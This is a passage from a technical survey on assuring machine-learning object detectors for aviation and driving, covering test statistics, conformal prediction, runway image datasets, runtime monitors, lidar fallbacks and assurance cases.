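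Any failure during the test raises the bound. After one failure it is about 4.7/n, so supporting a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 470,000 trials instead of the 300,000 that suffice with no failures. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) gives an example in which a detector passes if it misses fewer than 149 of 100,000 stop-sign images. With 148 misses, the observed miss rate is 0.148% and the 95% upper limit is about 0.17%.

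### From images to flights

In *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?*, Alecu, Bonnin and colleagues (2022) studied one railway and one automotive example and found error rates far from what the safety objectives required. One remedy they discuss is combining several images taken over time.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how this changes the requirement for a single image. The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A missing warning is a minor failure, and the safety assessment lets the detection component miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The component receives 12 images in the time available and confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six. It therefore fails if the detector misses the sign in seven or more:

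P(failure) = Σ C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k = 7 to 12

Here p is the miss rate per image, and C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from 12. At p = 0.1, the formula gives about 1 failure in 20,000, a quarter of the permitted rate. The highest miss rate that stays within the permitted rate is p = 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1. A detector that misses one image in ten could therefore be good enough for this function.

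The formula assumes that misses are independent, which Pai acknowledges is false for consecutive video images. Pai uses it only to set the requirement and says that testers must verify the component with realistic, correlated sequences. Such testing is essential because detectors with the same miss rate per image can miss very different proportions of signs altogether. Suppose a detector finds nine signs out of ten in every image but never finds the tenth, perhaps because that sign is dirty. Its miss rate per image is also 0.1, but it misses one sign in ten altogether, 500 times the permitted rate.

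Testers therefore have to count signs rather than images. By the rule of three, they would need 15,000 independent encounters with signs and no misses. Pai's analysis also assumes that nothing in the scene could be mistaken for a "No Entry" sign, so it excludes false alarms caused by unknown objects.

For cars, the traffic situation also matters, because many perception errors have no consequences. Using driving data from German motorways, *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) calculates that the perception error rate must be below 1 in 100,000 for the whole vehicle to average a million hours between failures.

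### Why video frames add little evidence

An aircraft flying at 70 metres a second takes about 82 seconds to go from 6,000 metres to 280 metres before the landing threshold. A camera that takes 30 images a second records about 2,450 images in that time, all showing the same runway in the same weather. A test set of 300,000 images could therefore come from only 122 approaches.

A standard formula for grouped samples estimates how many independent images they are worth:

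n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of images per approach and ρ is the correlation between failures on two images from the same approach. If ρ is only 0.1, the 300,000 images are equivalent to about 1,220 independent ones. With no failures, they would support a failure rate of 0.25% per image, not 0.001%. If the detector always succeeds or fails on a whole approach, ρ is 1 and the images are equivalent to only 122 independent ones.

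Test flights can't supply the missing evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) treats a complete flight as one trial and estimates that flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000 trials. By the rule of three, 1,000 flights without a failure support an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate per flight. The paper argues that this can be enough for conventional software, because regulators initially need confidence only in the first few months of service with a small fleet. Failure-free service then provides evidence for the next period.

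That argument also relies on evidence from the development process that there is a good chance the software has no faults. A detector with 97% recall misses some objects, so its developers cannot make that claim. They could still gather evidence from early service, but the first flights would need another safeguard.

### Conformal prediction for boxes

Testing estimates how often a box is wrong. Conformal prediction uses held-out images to widen each box so that it contains the whole object at a chosen rate. With 99 calibration images and a target of 90%, the procedure for a runway detector is:

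1. Run the trained detector on 99 labelled images that developers did not use for training.
2. For each image, measure how far every side of the box would have to move outwards for the box to contain the whole runway. If the box falls 3 pixels short on the left, 6 on the right and none elsewhere, the error is 6.
3. Sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest.
4. Move all four sides of every new box outwards by that amount.

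If the 90th smallest error is 7 pixels, a box from 100 to 200 pixels across and 300 to 350 pixels down expands to 93 to 207 across and 293 to 357 down.

A new image brings the number of errors to 100. If all the images come from the same source in no particular order, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The widened box contains the runway if that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. In general, the required rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of errors before the new image is added and α is the permitted miss rate. The proof does not depend on the detector's quality, though a poor detector will need wide margins.

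Stricter targets need more images. A target of 99% needs at least 99 images, and with exactly 99 the margin is the largest error among them. A target of 99.999% needs at least 99,999 images, about a third of the 300,000 trials in the zero-failure bound, because the guarantee is weaker. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina et al., 2025) explains that the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets and new images that might have occurred, and does not apply to each calibration set separately. With 99 images and a target of 90%, about one calibration set in 20 would give a true coverage below 85%.

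Like the detection-rate guarantee for unseen categories, this guarantee is an average over all kinds of image. A detector could therefore meet its target while cutting off part of every distant runway, if images of distant runways were rare enough.

### The runway results

*Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) had already widened boxes this way on images taken from a train driver's perspective. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to runways. It used small versions of YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 trained on 11,546 synthetic images, and its conformal experiments used both real and synthetic images. Each image had one labelled runway.

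They aimed for only 70% coverage. They calculated a separate margin for each side of the box and allowed each side to fall short in 7.5% of cases, so the four rates add up to at most 30%. They tried margins of a fixed number of pixels and margins proportional to the size of the box. The last column of the table shows what they call conformal mAP, which is AP when a box counts as correct only if it also contains the whole runway.

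| Detector and margin | Coverage | Average margin per side | AP | Conformal mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, none | – | – | 96.9% | 0.8% |
| YOLOv5, fixed | 77.1% | 8.8 pixels | 92.7% | 56.9% |
| YOLOv5, proportional | 75.9% | 12.2 pixels | 96.2% | 55.8% |
| YOLOv6, none | – | – | 98.1% | 1.3% |
| YOLOv6, fixed | 75.7% | 7.0 pixels | 95.1% | 55.8% |
| YOLOv6, proportional | 73.9% | 9.9 pixels | 96.7% | 52.7% |

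All four versions exceeded the target. Zouzou and colleagues attribute this to the separate margins, which allow for the worst case, in which no two sides fall short on the same image.

In the rows without a margin, two detectors with an AP above 96% almost never drew a box that contained the whole runway. This is less surprising given that only one box in 16 will contain the runway if each side is equally likely to fall just inside or just outside the true edge. The next stage of a landing system needs all the corners, and ordinary AP is a poor measure of whether it will receive them.

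Widening the boxes by a modest average of 11% to 16% in each dimension largely corrected this, but about a quarter of the widened boxes still cut off part of the runway. The study shows that the method works as intended, but it does not show that the boxes contain the whole runway often enough for landing an aircraft.

### What the coverage figure leaves out

The guarantee requires the calibration and operational images to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the images is equally likely. Images from the same landing approach break this condition if developers treat them as separate examples. A change in conditions, such as calibrating by day and flying at night, also breaks it.

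The training images do not have to be exchangeable with the calibration and test images. Developers can therefore train a detector on synthetic images and calibrate it on real ones, which is better than the reverse if real images are scarce.

Coverage also applies only to objects for which the detector predicted a box. Zouzou and colleagues calculate errors from pairs of predicted and true boxes, so they calculate no error for a runway without a predicted box.

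To address missing boxes, Andéol and colleagues first use the calibration images to choose a confidence threshold that usually keeps at least as many boxes as there are labelled objects, and then widen the boxes. The simplest version only counts boxes, so a false box on a motorway can offset a missed runway in the count. The threshold also cannot restore an object for which the detector produced no candidate box.

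The method can also return a set of possible labels for each box and guarantee how often the set contains the right one. For a balloon, an air-traffic detector might return "drone or helicopter". A larger set would not help, because "balloon" is not one of the detector's labels. Unlabelled balloons in the calibration images also do not count as errors, so a system could meet the guarantee and still fail on every unknown object.

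### Where the test images come from

Many public studies of runway detection use the LARD data set. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (*LARD*, 2023) created it because they knew of no public set of runway images from a forward-facing aircraft camera. They rendered most of the images in Google Earth Studio, which shows satellite imagery from any chosen position. Someone marks the four corners of a runway once, and software then calculates where the corners appear in every image.

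| Part of LARD at its release | Images | Runways | Airports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, synthetic | 14,433 | 32 | 16 |
| Test, synthetic | 2,221 | 79 | 40 |
| Test, real | 103 | 38 | 36 |

The real images came from landing videos, and people labelled them by hand. The collection later grew to 1,800 real images, according to Chigot and colleagues. The original 103 would be enough to meet a conformal target of 99%, using the largest error among them, but not a much stricter one.

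The number of runways limits the evidence more than the number of images does. Ducoffe and colleagues chose a few hundred training images per runway as a compromise, because thousands of similar images would add little independent information. If a detector's failures depend mainly on the runway, a perfect result on the 79 synthetic test runways supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 3.8% (3/79), at 95% confidence.

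Test results also depend on whether the images show runways absent from the training data. Zouzou and colleagues' training and validation sets together have almost exactly as many images as LARD's original training set, so the two sets probably show the same 32 runways. This may partly explain why YOLOv5's validation AP, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, was as high as 97.1%.

LARD 2.0 covers about 980 runways at 260 airports, and Bougacha and colleagues reserve about half the airports for testing. Their YOLOv8 model had an AP of 69.7%, on the same scale as the earlier figure. The two AP figures come from different detectors and tasks, but a test on unfamiliar airports is much closer to what an aircraft will encounter.

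The images in LARD 2.0 come from five sources: Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and the flight simulators X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator. Bougacha and colleagues trained one model on each source, one on each combination of four, and one on all five. The model trained on all five had the best average result. The model trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on the rest, so even two synthetic versions of a runway can differ enough to cause failures. The same camera positions appear in several sources, so the dataset has far fewer independent scenes than its 110,000 images.

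### The gap between synthetic and real images

Chigot and colleagues tested the use of synthetic training data on real images. They had 1,000 real daytime training images from 19 airports and used X-Plane to generate 10,000 synthetic images of 199 airports, with half the images set at night. The test set had 200 real daytime images and 200 real nighttime images from eight airports that were not in the training data.

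| Training images | AP by day | AP by night |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.6% | 15.2% |
| Synthetic only | 57.6% | 43.2% |
| Real and synthetic | 66.8% | 43.4% |
| Real and synthetic, with adaptation | 67.5% | 43.8% |

The adaptation in the last row penalises the network during training for representing synthetic and real runways differently. It improved the results only slightly.

Training on synthetic images nearly tripled AP at night, but the best model still scored about 24 points lower at night than by day. No model was trained on real night images, so the study cannot show how much of this difference comes from the simulator and how much from the difficulty of seeing runways in the dark. Some of the errors may also be in the labels, which software calculated from GPS positions. The labels could be wrong if the camera was miscalibrated or clouds hid the runway.

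The gap between synthetic and real images is more serious in testing than in training. An applicant who trains a detector on synthetic images can test it on real ones to see whether the synthetic images helped. If the test images are synthetic too, a good result may show only that the detector works in the simulator. The *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) therefore recommends validating a system on data from the same camera and processing chain it will use in operation.

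### Arguing that the data cover the ODD

In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) give an example of a coverage argument. They translate the operational design domain (ODD) into image properties, such as the runway's position and size in the picture, and then check the LARD dataset against four requirements: suitable sources, completeness, representativeness and accurate labels.

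For completeness, they plot the aircraft positions and show that these fill the permitted approach cone. They also map the airports to show that the landscapes vary. For representativeness, they compare the training and test sets and find similar distributions of runway positions and box sizes, though runways in the real images tend to appear further towards the bottom right, probably because of where the cameras were in the cockpit.

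This evidence is useful but has two weaknesses. Cappi and colleagues assume that the test set represents the ODD faithfully and then compare the training set with it. The same generator also produced almost all the images in both sets, so agreement between the sets is only weak evidence about real flights. They leave the comparison of synthetic and real images for future work.

They also restricted the ODD to clear daylight because Google Earth Studio could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes. Later versions of the generator can produce other conditions. The restriction is legitimate if the aircraft uses the detector only in clear daylight, but it means that complete coverage of an ODD may partly reflect how narrowly developers defined it.

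Even within the ODD, the proportions matter. LARD 2.0 has ten positions in each of three distance ranges, which are 1,500, 2,000 and 2,220 metres long. At constant speed, an aircraft spends 26% of the approach in the farthest range, but a third of the planned images come from there. Testers can correct this by weighting the failure rate in each range by its share of operation:

overall failure rate = Σ (share of operation × failure rate)

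Estimating a detector's failure rate from test data requires knowing what share of its operation each condition makes up, and having test images for every condition with a meaningful share. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) argues that nobody can fully describe the distribution of inputs for a system as complex as automated driving, so a measured failure rate is only an approximation.

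Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) argue in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* that withheld test sets have little statistical foundation. In their view, most image collections are quota samples, in which developers decide how many images they want of each type and then take whatever is convenient. Statistical theory supports conclusions from such a sample only under strict conditions, including that selection within each group is close to random. Controlling for more factors does not solve this, because the sample can still be unrepresentative in ways that nobody controlled. They recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions instead of relying on accuracy.

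Their objection applies strongly to synthetic runway images, which contain a lorry only if someone puts one there. If one real approach in 1,000 has an unlisted object on the runway, adding more synthetic images of clear runways will not show how the detector responds to such an object.

The objection is weaker when developers can record operations as they happen. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that all the X-rays taken at one hospital in a year could serve as a random sample for that hospital, if its images change little from year to year. An airline could record every approach, or a random selection of them, on the routes where it plans to use the detector. The recordings would include objects that nobody had thought to list, in roughly their true proportions. By the rule of three, 3,000 independent approaches have a 95% chance of including at least one appearance of an object that appears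 once in 1,000 approaches. The airline would need three million approaches to have the same chance of recording an object that appears once in a million.

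## Runtime monitors and fallback systems

Even millions of recorded landing approaches may not include the object that a detector gets wrong. Engineers can add a runtime monitor to try to identify, during the flight, when the detector should not be trusted, so that the system can switch to a simpler fallback.

Run-time assurance comes from control engineering. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes the version in the industry standard ASTM F3269, which pairs a complex function that engineers cannot fully assure in advance with a safety monitor and a switch. When the monitor detects that a limit has been crossed, the switch gives control to a recovery function. For an air taxi whose detector looks for people on the landing pad, the recovery function might be an automatic hover or a human pilot.

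The detector can then be imperfect, but the monitor has to notice the failures that matter, and the recovery function has to be safe.

### What a monitor can observe

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) divides monitors into those that check the operating conditions, those that check the input and those that check the model's behaviour. The table splits the last group into monitors of the model's internal state and monitors of its output.

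| What the monitor observes | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Compares altitude, speed or position with the limits in the ODD, usually using other sensors | Any error within those limits |
| Input image | Compares properties such as brightness with those of the training images | Small changes in content |
| Internal state of the network | Compares features or logits with those from correct detections | Objects to which the network barely responds |
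| Consistency of the output | Compares boxes over time, with known geometry or with another sensor | Errors that are themselves consistent |

Monitors that check operating conditions mostly apply fixed rules, so engineers can verify them the way they verify other software. The limits in the next two rows usually come from training data.

Dario and colleagues reserve the term "out-of-distribution monitor" for monitors that use only the input. Most methods published under that name, including many anomaly scores, use the detector's features or outputs. An alarm from one of these methods could mean that the image is unusual or that the network made a mistake, so Dario and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge them by the network's errors they catch.

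### Three monitors on one runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested this scheme on a small YOLO runway detector, trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways from LARD. They gave it three monitors:

- The first checked that the aircraft's position and attitude were within a permitted approach cone.
- The second measured the image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (how varied its grey levels are), and rejected images with an extreme value for any of them.
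- The third grouped the logits of correct training detections, drew limits around each group, and rejected detections outside all of these limits.

The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a false box, at an IoU threshold of 0.7. All figures in the table are percentages of the whole test set.

| Monitors in use | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct results rejected |
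|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Input | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Internal state | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

The monitors caught partly different errors, and together they removed almost half of all errors by rejecting 40.8% of the images. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have removed 8.2 percentage points of error instead of 9.7. The error rate among accepted images was still 17.7%. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitored system's availability is too low for safety-critical use.

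About 38% of the images the internal monitor rejected contained an error, compared with about 22% for each of the others. This comparison slightly understates the value of the first monitor, which is meant to enforce the operational design domain (ODD). Rejecting an image outside the ODD is correct even if the detector finds the runway, because there is no evidence that the detector works under those conditions.

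The ranking changed when the team added blur, fog, noise and brightness changes. Under the heaviest noise, the detector made errors on 81.6% of images. The input monitor rejected all of those images, while the internal monitor caught errors on only 4.7% of all images. The noise had also disrupted the values that the internal monitor relied on. But under the lightest noise, the input monitor also rejected nearly all of the 68.1% of images that the detector still got right.

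None of these changes put an unlisted object on the runway.

### People below a landing air taxi

Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center tested monitors in flight. Their detector, a small version of YOLOv7, looks for people on a landing pad through a downward-facing camera. The ODD covers heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres a second, camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical, and a fenced area of one airfield. One monitor checks these limits, and another checks the same four image properties that Dario and colleagues later used. A safety switch treats the detector's bounding boxes as trustworthy only if both checks pass.

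In October 2022 the team flew a six-rotor drone over mannequins twelve times, deliberately going outside the limits on some flights. The drone recorded 6,993 images, and the team labelled a random 587 of them, which contained 684 objects.

| Images counted | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Only those within the ODD | 0.96 | 0.87 |

This is a real improvement, but its size depends on how many bad images the team chose to include. Flights at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees were likely to lower the results in the first row. The second row is more informative about safety. The detector still missed about one person in eight when every operating limit was met. A hovering aircraft can check the same area up to 15 times a second, but someone who is hard to see in one image will often be hard to see in the next.

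The ODD's lower height limit is also awkward for a landing system because it excludes the last 20 metres of an air taxi's descent, when someone could still walk onto the pad.

For the final flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge measure completely separated the taped images, where it was at most 0.01, from the comparison images, where it was at least 0.1. This is good evidence that a simple input monitor can catch a camera fault, but not that it can catch unfamiliar objects. An object of 20 × 20 pixels fills only 0.03% of the detector's 1,280 × 960 image, too little to noticeably shift an average such as brightness.

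The monitors sent their results to an operator's video screen and were not connected to the autopilot, so the flights did not test whether an aircraft would switch to its fallback in time.

### Checking runway corners against each other

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), Valentin, Katz and colleagues check the output of the second stage of runway detection, which locates the runway's corners. Their network predicts each corner's position and its uncertainty, given as a standard deviation in pixels. But the network can predict a wrong position with low uncertainty when an image is unfamiliar, so they add a check adapted from satellite navigation, where receivers compare signals from several satellites to find a faulty one.

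1. Find the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the four predicted corners, giving uncertain corners less weight.
2. Calculate where the corners of the real runway, whose dimensions are known, would appear from that position.
3. Measure the differences between the calculated and predicted corners, divide them by the predicted standard deviations, and add up the squares.
4. Reject the result if the total, T, is too large.

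Four corners provide eight coordinates, and position and attitude take up six numbers, which leaves two to check. If the predicted uncertainties are right, the chance that a correct result exceeds a threshold t is then

P(T > t) = e^(−t/2)

A false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would need a threshold of 13.8. (The printed algorithm seems to have its final comparison the wrong way round, since it would reject small differences and accept large ones.)

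On LARD images, the average corner error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on the network. With a conventional output layer, the same networks had errors of 1.5 to 10.6 pixels. The predicted uncertainties were slightly too small, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use.

To test the check, they imitated a mistake the network sometimes makes by placing the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The T values for these faulty results were clearly separate from those for normal ones. They show this in a plot but give no detection or false alarm rate, and they did not test smaller faults.

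The accuracy figures are probably optimistic. Valentin and colleagues split the images at random, so the same runways are likely to appear in both training and validation. Dario and colleagues split theirs by runway to avoid this. Valentin and colleagues also cropped every image around the true runway, so their figures exclude any mistakes by the detector that would normally supply the crop.

The check is still strong because the runway's dimensions come from a survey, not from the training images. It can reject a strange result without an example of what caused it. Its main weakness is an error that moves all the corners together, which can look exactly like a correct view from a different position. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that such an error is undetectable in the extreme case. A taxiway of similar proportions beside the runway might cause this error. The check would also miss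 a lorry on the runway, because the lorry need not move the corners at all.

### Safety nets

A safety net removes the need to guess when the network is wrong, by storing every input on which it fails. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, studied this for collision-avoidance advice such as "climb" or "turn left". The advice comes from a table too large for current aircraft computers, so engineers compress it:

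1. Train small neural networks to reproduce the table.
2. Run them on every input in the table.
3. Store each input that gives a wrong answer, with the right answer, in a smaller table.
4. In flight, look in the smaller table first and use a network only if the input is not there.

They built safety nets for two simplified systems, one giving horizontal advice and one vertical.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
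|---|---|---|
| Inputs checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Correct without the smaller table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks and smaller table | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |

Using only lookup tables would require at least 4,096 MiB. The networks and the smaller table together match the original table on every listed input, no matter how poor the networks are, because a worse network only makes the smaller table longer.

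This result is much stronger than any for detectors, but it requires a correct answer for every input and a finite list of inputs short enough to check completely. The guarantee also applies only to the listed values. In flight, the system rounds each measurement to the nearest listed value, and the proof does not show that the advice is right for measurements in between.

Developers do not have a table of the correct boxes for every possible camera image, and they could not run a detector on all of those images. They could store the images on which a detector is known to fail, but a new image would almost never match a stored one exactly. The collision-avoidance systems do not have this problem because their inputs are a few numbers, such as distance and heading. They also assume that every other aircraft broadcasts its position, so a balloon without a transmitter would not appear in their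 inputs.

### When the detector and monitor fail together

Suppose a detector misses 1 object in 100, and a monitor that should catch those misses also fails on 1 object in 100. It is tempting to multiply the two and claim a combined failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The correct formula is

P(both fail) = P(detector fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the detector has failed)

The last factor equals 1 in 100 only if the monitor fails independently of the detector. If the monitor fails on half of the detector's misses, the combined failure rate is 1 in 200.

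| Out of 10,000 objects | Independent failures | Monitor fails on half of the detector's misses |
|---|---|---|
| Detector fails | 100 | 100 |
| Monitor fails | 100 | 100 |
| Both fail | 1 | 50 |

Separate tests of the two components would give the same results in both columns, so they cannot show which column applies. Even a slight dependence matters. If p is the failure rate of each component and ρ is the correlation between their failures,

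P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.01, a correlation of only 0.01 doubles the combined rate.

Testers need to try the monitor on the detector's actual misses. By the rule of three, they would need about 300 independent misses, all caught by the monitor, to support a claim that the monitor fails on at most 1% of misses. If the detector misses one object in 100, collecting that many misses takes about 30,000 objects.

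In Dario and colleagues' main experiment, the three monitors together accepted 52% of the images on which the detector was wrong, so an assumption of half is not pessimistic.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tried to predict when a YOLO detector would miss a person in an everyday photograph. Monitors that used only the detector's own features barely predicted the misses, with AUROC values of 52.5% to 54.3%, where 50% is chance. The detector found 64.3% of people without a monitor. With these monitors rejecting 5% of good images, it found 65.1% to 65.5% of the people in the images that remained.

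Adding features from DINO, a separate vision network with much broader training, raised the figure to 84.5%. Part of the gain came from training the new monitor, unlike the simpler ones, on examples of the detector's misses. On unfamiliar kinds of image, such as drawings, tattoos and bad weather, the detector still missed about two thirds of the people in the images that the new monitor accepted. Its recall on those images averaged 34.2%, against 29.1% with no monitor.

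A runtime monitor is least likely to fail independently of the detector when an object is unknown. If the detector's backbone produces drone-like features for a balloon, a monitor that uses the same features will probably accept it as a normal drone. If the backbone hardly responds to the balloon, the monitor has little information to use. A separate network trained on the same images may fail too.

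The labels used to train a monitor can make this worse. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a monitor to recognise when a lidar-based detector had missed something on the road ahead. Their labels cover eight types of road user. If the detector misses a mattress on the road but finds every labelled object, that moment counts as error-free, and the monitor learns to accept it. Developers of an air-traffic monitor would face the same problem with unlabelled balloons.

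### Sensing obstacles without naming them

A sensor that measures distance, such as lidar or radar, can detect an object without identifying it. A geometric algorithm can then search the sensor's data for anything that sticks up from the ground. The algorithm uses no class list or training images, so it does not miss an object just because the detector was not trained to recognize it.

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) proposed comparing such an algorithm's output with a neural network's to detect dangerous misses, and *Perception Simplex* (2022) used the algorithm as a backup for self-driving cars. *Perception Simplex* used lidar partly because lidar's distance errors grow in proportion to distance, while those of a pair of cameras grow with the square of the distance.

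*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapts the idea to air taxis. A lidar under the aircraft scans the landing area, and an algorithm compares the slopes between neighbouring laser returns, treating a sudden change as an obstacle. It can also detect something covering the centre of the pad, because the measured distance is then shorter than the aircraft's known height above the pad. When the algorithm finds an obstacle in the landing path that the neural network has not reported, the aircraft stops and hovers.

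The design guarantees detection when two neighbouring laser returns must hit the obstacle. For a minimum obstacle size s and an angle of Δ degrees between returns, this is true up to a distance of

D = 180s / (2πΔ)

The aircraft must also descend slowly enough to stop within that distance:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is its maximum deceleration and L is the delay before it reacts. The table uses the paper's 1-degree scanning step, an assumed laser spacing of at most 1 degree, and invented values of 2 metres per second squared for a and 0.2 seconds for L.

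| Smallest dimension of the obstacle | Guaranteed detection distance | Highest safe descent speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 metres | 8.6 metres | 5.5 metres a second |
| 0.5 metres | 14.3 metres | 7.2 metres a second |
| 1 metre | 28.6 metres | 10.3 metres a second |

A person seen from above may be only about 0.3 metres from front to back, so the guarantee would apply only in the last few metres of the descent. The lidar may well detect the person earlier, since one return can be enough. Bansal, Zhao and colleagues also update the braking value *a* during the flight, so that the aircraft does not always have to descend slowly enough for its worst possible braking.

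For unlisted objects, this guarantee is better evidence than any anomaly score because it specifies a size and a distance that testers can check, while an anomaly score measures resemblance to the training data. However, fog and rain shorten the lidar's range, and the guarantee excludes surfaces that are transparent or absorb the laser light. Cables may be too thin to detect. A painted cross has no height, so a geometric algorithm cannot find it.

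Distance is a bigger problem for collision avoidance in cruise, where an aircraft has to detect a balloon from much further away than a few tens of metres. Radar has a longer range and works in cloud, but a balloon's fabric envelope reflects radio waves weakly. Radar and lidar therefore probably have blind spots too, though different ones from a camera's.

Detecting an object without classifying it helps only if the rest of the system acts on the detection. Uber's self-driving software in Tempe detected a pedestrian early enough to stop, but did not brake in time.

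### False alarms and missing fallbacks

A monitor could catch every detector error by rejecting every output, so whether it is usable depends on how often it raises false alarms. When Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor was set to catch 95% of the moments when the detector had missed a road user, it also flagged 76% of the moments when nothing was wrong. At a target of 50%, its false alarm rate fell to 24%.

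A false alarm during a landing approach could cause a needless go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the landing, climbs and tries again. This is a normal manoeuvre, but it uses fuel, adds to the crew's workload and puts the aircraft back among other traffic. If there were an obstacle on the runway in 1 of every 10,000 approaches, and the monitor raised a false alarm in 1 of every 100, crews would make about 100 needless go-arounds for every necessary one and might begin to ignore the alarm.

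A rate of 1 in 100 per approach is also hard to achieve. The approach from 6,000 to 280 metres produces about 2,450 images. If each image had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, 91% of approaches would include at least one. The system could wait for several alarms in a row before acting, but this takes time and helps less when one cause affects many consecutive images. Uber's one-second braking delay shows the danger of waiting too long.

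A milder response can reduce the disruption a fallback causes. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier designs for cars because they could respond to a missed obstacle only with a full stop. In its design, the safety layer first sends the obstacle's constraints to the main system and requests a new plan. It overrides the main system only if the new plan fails its checks.

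They also let the safety layer use some neural network outputs, such as lane positions, if these do not depend on the obstacle detector. They count two functions as independent when neither uses the other's output, even if both use the same sensors. This stops an error in one from spreading to the other, but fog could still cause both to fail.

Their safety proof assumes that the vehicle starts in a state where a safe action is available, and that this action always leads to another such state. A car can often satisfy this by stopping, but an aeroplane cannot stop in the air, and an air taxi can hover only while its battery lasts. Torens and colleagues note that a false detection of a person is harmless as long as the aircraft can wait, ask a pilot for help or land elsewhere, but may become dangerous once those options run out. Someone could exploit this by causing false alarms at several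 landing sites at once.

Handing control to a pilot also has limits, because the pilot needs time to understand the situation and an aircraft with nobody on board may have lost its radio link. If the fallback is another camera-based detector, it may fail on the same object as the first. Torens and colleagues add that designers must decide whether the learned component may be switched on again after an alarm, and must prevent rapid switching back and forth.

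Developers therefore have to show that a fallback is available at every point where the monitor might raise an alarm. For an air taxi, this could mean requiring enough battery charge at the start of the descent to climb away and reach another pad that is known to be clear.

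## Detectors taken through an assurance process

A developer applying for approval has to combine test results, proofs, monitors and development records into one argument. An assurance case is a structured form of this argument. It starts with a claim that the system is safe enough for a stated use, divides this into smaller claims, and supports each of the smallest with evidence. It also states the assumptions and conditions on which each claim depends.

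The table compares three detectors whose developers have published at least part of this process. One is a research prototype that reads airport signs, one is a commercial product that detects other aircraft, and the third, SMIRK, is an emergency-braking system for a simulated car.

| | Runway sign classifier | Daedalean's traffic detection | SMIRK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Reads signs aloud to a taxiing pilot | Alerts pilots to other air traffic | Brakes for pedestrians |
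| Main hazard | A missed or misread sign | A missed aircraft | A missed pedestrian, or braking for nothing |
| Requirements | DAL D, with over 95% of signs found | DAL C | At most 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 metres |
| Data | 500 synthetic images and about 50 real ones | Recordings from flights in Europe and the US | Several hundred thousand synthetic images |
| Main evidence | Peer review and tests | Tests on separate data, and audits by regulators | A complete assurance case |
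| Unknown objects | Test images of text that is not on a sign | A check that inputs fit the expected distribution | A guard that rejects unfamiliar objects |
| Outcome | Met the DAL D objectives that the team examined | Approval unclear | Met its requirements, according to its developers |

### The runway sign classifier

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, designed a hypothetical system that finds airport signs with a forward-facing camera. A small YOLO network draws a box around each sign and labels it "mandatory" or "information". Ordinary text-recognition software then reads the words inside the box.

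The team considered three uses for the same network and found that the amount of evidence needed depends on the use. If the network only reads signs aloud, the pilot can still see them, so a failure has minor effects and DAL D is enough. If it brakes the aircraft when the crew ignores a "do not enter" sign, it needs DAL C. If it helps to steer an aircraft with no pilot, it needs DAL B or A.

The DAL D version went through the software standard DO-178C. The written requirements and the training images together served as the software's high-level requirements. Reviewers checked the images for accuracy and traced them to the written requirements. Testers sorted the test images into folders named after the requirement each image tested. This restores some traceability from requirements to images, but not to the network's weights.

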